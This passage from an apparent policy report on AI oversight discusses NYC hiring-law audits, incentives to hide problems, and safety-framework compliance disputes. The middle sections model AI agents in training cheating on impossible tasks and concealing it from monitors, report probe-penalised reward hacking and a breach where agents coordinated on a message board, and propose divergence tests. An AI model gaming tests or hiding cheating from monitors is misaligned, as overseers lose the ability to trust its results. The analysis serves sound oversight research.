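Sources disagree about whether DCWP had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no proactive investigatory powers, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely used it. DCWP could at least read public documents without a complaint, since the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The agency has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division, and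 advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Repeating the test calls would show whether complaints now reach the agency.

### How a partial check can make matters worse

A narrow audit can create false confidence, because an agency that passes it may not look for other problems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women were 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired by employers. Those figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, which is above the 0.8 threshold, and the difference was not statistically significant. An audit of the whole process found five disparities. For example, the ratio for shortlisting was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, and salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

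*Applied and Filtered* also cites the New York study, but describes all 391 employers as "covered" by the law. Wright and colleagues could not establish that the law covered them all, so even the published figures can make readers too confident about how many companies are in breach.

Rules can also shift an activity to places they do not cover. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. If the tools were biased, this protected applicants in the city but no one else. Someone who counted only the tools used in New York would have judged the change a complete success.

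Companies can save money by hiding problems when the penalty is smaller than the cost of disclosure. Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit showing a poor impact ratio could become evidence in one. An employer that suspects its tool is biased may find it cheaper to withhold the audit or never commission one.

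### A model of penalties in AI training

The same problem can arise when developers penalise their own AI models. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) analyses it mathematically. The analysis covers AI systems in training, not regulators or fined companies, but the paper's recommendations extend to developers because they hold most of the evidence about whether a correction worked.

In the mathematical model, an agent faces a series of tasks, some of them impossible. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that it cannot do the task. A monitor catches open cheating more often than concealed cheating. Training then makes the option with the highest net reward more common.

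The table applies his formulas to invented values. Completing a task adds 1 to the net reward. Honest work on a solvable task subtracts 0.2, any cheating subtracts 0.05, and concealing it subtracts another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating.

| What the agent does | Payoff before any correction | Payoff if detected cheating earns nothing | Payoff if no cheating earns anything |
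|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Cheats in a concealed way | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

Before any correction, the agent earns the most reward by cheating openly on every task. When detected cheating earns no reward, the agent does best to work honestly on tasks it knows it can solve and to conceal its cheating on tasks it knows are impossible. Once training has had its full effect, the agent still cheats on all the impossible tasks, but the monitor flags 20% of them instead of 90%, so cheating appears to have fallen sharply to a developer looking at the alerts.

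Two conditions produce this result:

- Concealment beats open cheating when the difference between the two detection rates is greater than the cost of concealment. Here the difference is 0.70 and the cost is 0.05.
- Concealed cheating on impossible tasks stops paying only if the monitor's chance of catching it exceeds 1 minus the costs of cheating and concealment. Here it would have to catch more than 90%.

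An agent that is unsure whether it can solve a task may also cheat. With these values, it does better on average by concealed cheating than by honest work if it thinks the task has more than a 12.5% chance of being impossible. An extra penalty for detected cheating increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. A large enough penalty can still deter both, but here it would have to be more than 3.5 times the reward for a completed task, even if the monitor never flagged honest work as cheating.

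Developers can avoid the problem by removing the reward for all cheating, for example by repairing the test that the agent exploits, because the agent then gains nothing from concealment. But they can repair only the flaws they know about. Alternatively, they can keep the penalty and also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, that reward would have to exceed 0.70, and the developer would need to check some reports so that the agent did not dismiss difficult tasks as impossible. In Hochberg's simulations of a single neural network, the network often failed to report honestly unless it was rewarded for doing so from the start of training.

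Impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI has since said it will reward models for identifying broken tasks. Hochberg cautions that the breach does not prove that training had taught the models to evade a monitor.

### Evidence for penalties and for early reporting

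Penalties can work when detection is good. Hochberg reviews nine published experiments. In one, language models trained against a less accurate lie detector deceived users in more than 85% of responses. They answered honestly when the detector was more accurate, or when there were stronger limits on how far training could change the model. In another experiment, penalising obvious cheating prevented both the cheating and its spread to other misbehaviour.

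His reanalysis also contains evidence in favour of penalties. It uses published training runs in which coding models faced either no penalty or one of three levels of penalty based on a probe for deception. The pass rate on the test the models could see exceeded the pass rate on hidden tests by more than 30 percentage points in 72% of runs without a penalty (21 of 29), 53% at the lowest penalty, 34% at the middle one and 14% at the highest.

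Low probe scores were less reassuring. Hochberg checked each model's output with the probe in two ways, and 67 runs had low scores on both. In 33 of those runs, results on the visible test and the full set of tests still differed by more than 10 percentage points, so a developer that accepted a model because of its low probe scores would often have been wrong.

The reasoning extends to companies only by analogy, since a company can hire lawyers, lobby and anticipate a rule before it takes effect, but the incentives are similar. Suppose a state fined developers $1 million for every serious incident and discovered 20% of those they concealed. Reporting an incident would cost $1 million, while concealing one would cost $200,000 on average. Doubling the fine would double the amount a developer saves on average by concealing an incident.

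If the state instead fined only concealment, a developer that reported promptly would pay no fine. It might still stay silent if it expected publicity to lose it more than $200,000 in business, so confidentiality and a better chance of detection matter too. California already offers confidentiality but has few independent ways of detecting concealment.

Removing penalties altogether would put careful companies at a disadvantage because, as Hochberg observes, rigorous testing can delay launches and reduce revenue. OpenAI paused training after the July breach at a cost it called significant, but no law required the pause. The argument for protecting early reports is that many incidents otherwise go unrecorded. Hochberg cites a medical review from 2000 estimating that between 50% and 96% of adverse events went unreported.

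These arguments are compatible if the law protects the report and still punishes deliberate concealment and reckless conduct.

### Whether developers follow their own frameworks

California penalizes AI companies that depart from their safety frameworks, but how much this can achieve depends on what the frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54% overall.

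The largest difference was in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there was 20%, but combining the companies' best practices would have given 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field and that scoring involves judgement. Companies have since revised their frameworks, so the figures are a baseline rather than a current ranking.

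These scores measure what companies promise, and a company whose framework scored 34% could keep fewer of its promises than one whose framework scored 8%. Vague wording makes it hard to check whether a company has kept its promises. If a framework says that the company "may consider" pausing development, the company complies whether or not it ever pauses. There is less evidence about what companies do than about what they promise. Hochberg cites a study that used public information to score 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the average score was about half the maximum.

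Two complaints against OpenAI by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, show how disputes over compliance arise. In one, from February 2026, the group said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework without the safeguards that level required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

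The September complaint concerned a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet the state's requirements, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the reports published with the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

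OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said its newer framework explains how its practices align with the law. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July breach had made prominent.

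The missing tiers are a stronger basis for complaint than the disputed wording in February, because anyone can check whether a report contains them. Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately, so a report without tiers does not prove that nobody did the assessments. The attorney general could ask for the internal records and decide whether the framework and the law required OpenAI to publish the tiers.

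### A procedure for testing the whole chain

A regulator can learn more by sending something through the system than by reading its rules. One method is to run a fictional incident through the real channels:

1. Choose a situation from the coverage map and set the pass marks. An unreleased model that breaks into a hospital's network would be a good choice. The pass marks could be the legal deadlines, such as New York's 72 hours, plus a limit on how long an office may take to respond.
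2. Obtain permission from the heads of the developer and the receiving offices, but do not warn the staff who handle alerts. A fake report without permission could break the law or divert people from a real emergency. Give each message a code that lets the organisers identify and withdraw it.
3. Plant the first sign where a real one would appear, such as an alert in the developer's monitoring system. The organisers should then stay silent unless a real incident begins.
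4. Record when each person recognises the problem, whom they tell and what information they pass on.
5. Ask the final recipient to prepare the order or request they would issue, and to name the legal power behind it. Stop before anyone withdraws a real product.

Suppose the planted alert appears at 09:00 on Monday. An engineer recognises it at 15:00 on Tuesday, and the developer reports it to New York 43 hours later, at 10:00 on Thursday. The state office opens the report the following Wednesday and files it. The developer has met its deadline, but nobody with the power to order a repair knows about the problem.

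A second method is to send test findings for which the organisers already know the correct response. They could submit 20 fault reports through the channels that auditors, employees and the public use. A few should describe harmless events, so that an office cannot do well by treating every message as serious. To test repairs, a developer could plant faults in a copy of a model that has no outside connections.

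Three measures summarise the results:

- Time to notice is the time between the start of an event and the moment someone recognises it. Report the longest time as well as the median, since one slow case may do most of the damage.
- Share delivered is the number of real faults that reach someone able to act, divided by the number sent.
- Share corrected is the number of faults that an independent retest confirms as repaired, also divided by the number sent.

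If the organisers send reports of 20 real faults, 12 reports reach someone able to act and six faults are repaired, the share delivered is 60% and the share corrected is 30%. An office that counted only the 12 reports it received would leave out the eight lost on the way and put the share corrected at 50%.

The retest needs a monitor that the developer did not use in training. If the agent in the earlier example still cheats and conceals it on 100 impossible tasks, the training monitor would flag 20, while an independent monitor that catches 60% of concealed cheating would flag 60. Hochberg calls this comparison a divergence test. The test can fail if both monitors have the same blind spot, and the organisers must know how often each gives false alarms. He also wants developers to report how long detection and attribution took, whether a correction penalised the failure or removed its cause,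 and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result.

Public bodies have already tried parts of this procedure.

| Test | Use in AI oversight | Use in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional incident | Borrowed here from emergency planning | American nuclear plants regularly rehearse emergencies with state and local authorities |
| Sending a known finding | State auditors' test calls about hiring tools in New York City | State auditors' 25 test calls to New York's domestic violence hotline |
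| Independent review of the same cases | State auditors' second look at 32 companies' bias audits | Inspectors re-examine selected financial audits |
| Time to notice | Reconstructed afterwards for the Hugging Face breach | Security teams measure how long intruders go undetected |
| Share corrected | State auditors' follow-up on New York City's own use of AI | Auditors return to check whether public bodies carried out recommendations |

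The hotline audit found that too many calls went unanswered or took too long to answer (The Post-Journal, *Comptroller raises issues domestic violence hotline*, 2026). The follow-up on AI, which had a similarly practical purpose, found in August 2026 that the city had only partly carried out recommendations made in 2023 (McDonough, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026). Without the follow-up, an observer might have mistaken the recommendations for improvements.

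These AI examples concern hiring software and a city's own systems, so they are weak evidence about how a frontier safety office would perform. Small tests are also limited, because even if all 20 faults in a test reached the right person, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Organisers should repeat the test at unannounced times and vary the route, because an office that knows which message to expect can prepare for that message alone.

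Someone outside the chain should run the tests and publish the totals. State auditors are well placed to do this because they do not write the frameworks, receive the incident reports or earn fees from developers. New York could hold its first exercise soon after the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, while its office is still writing procedures and can change them easily.
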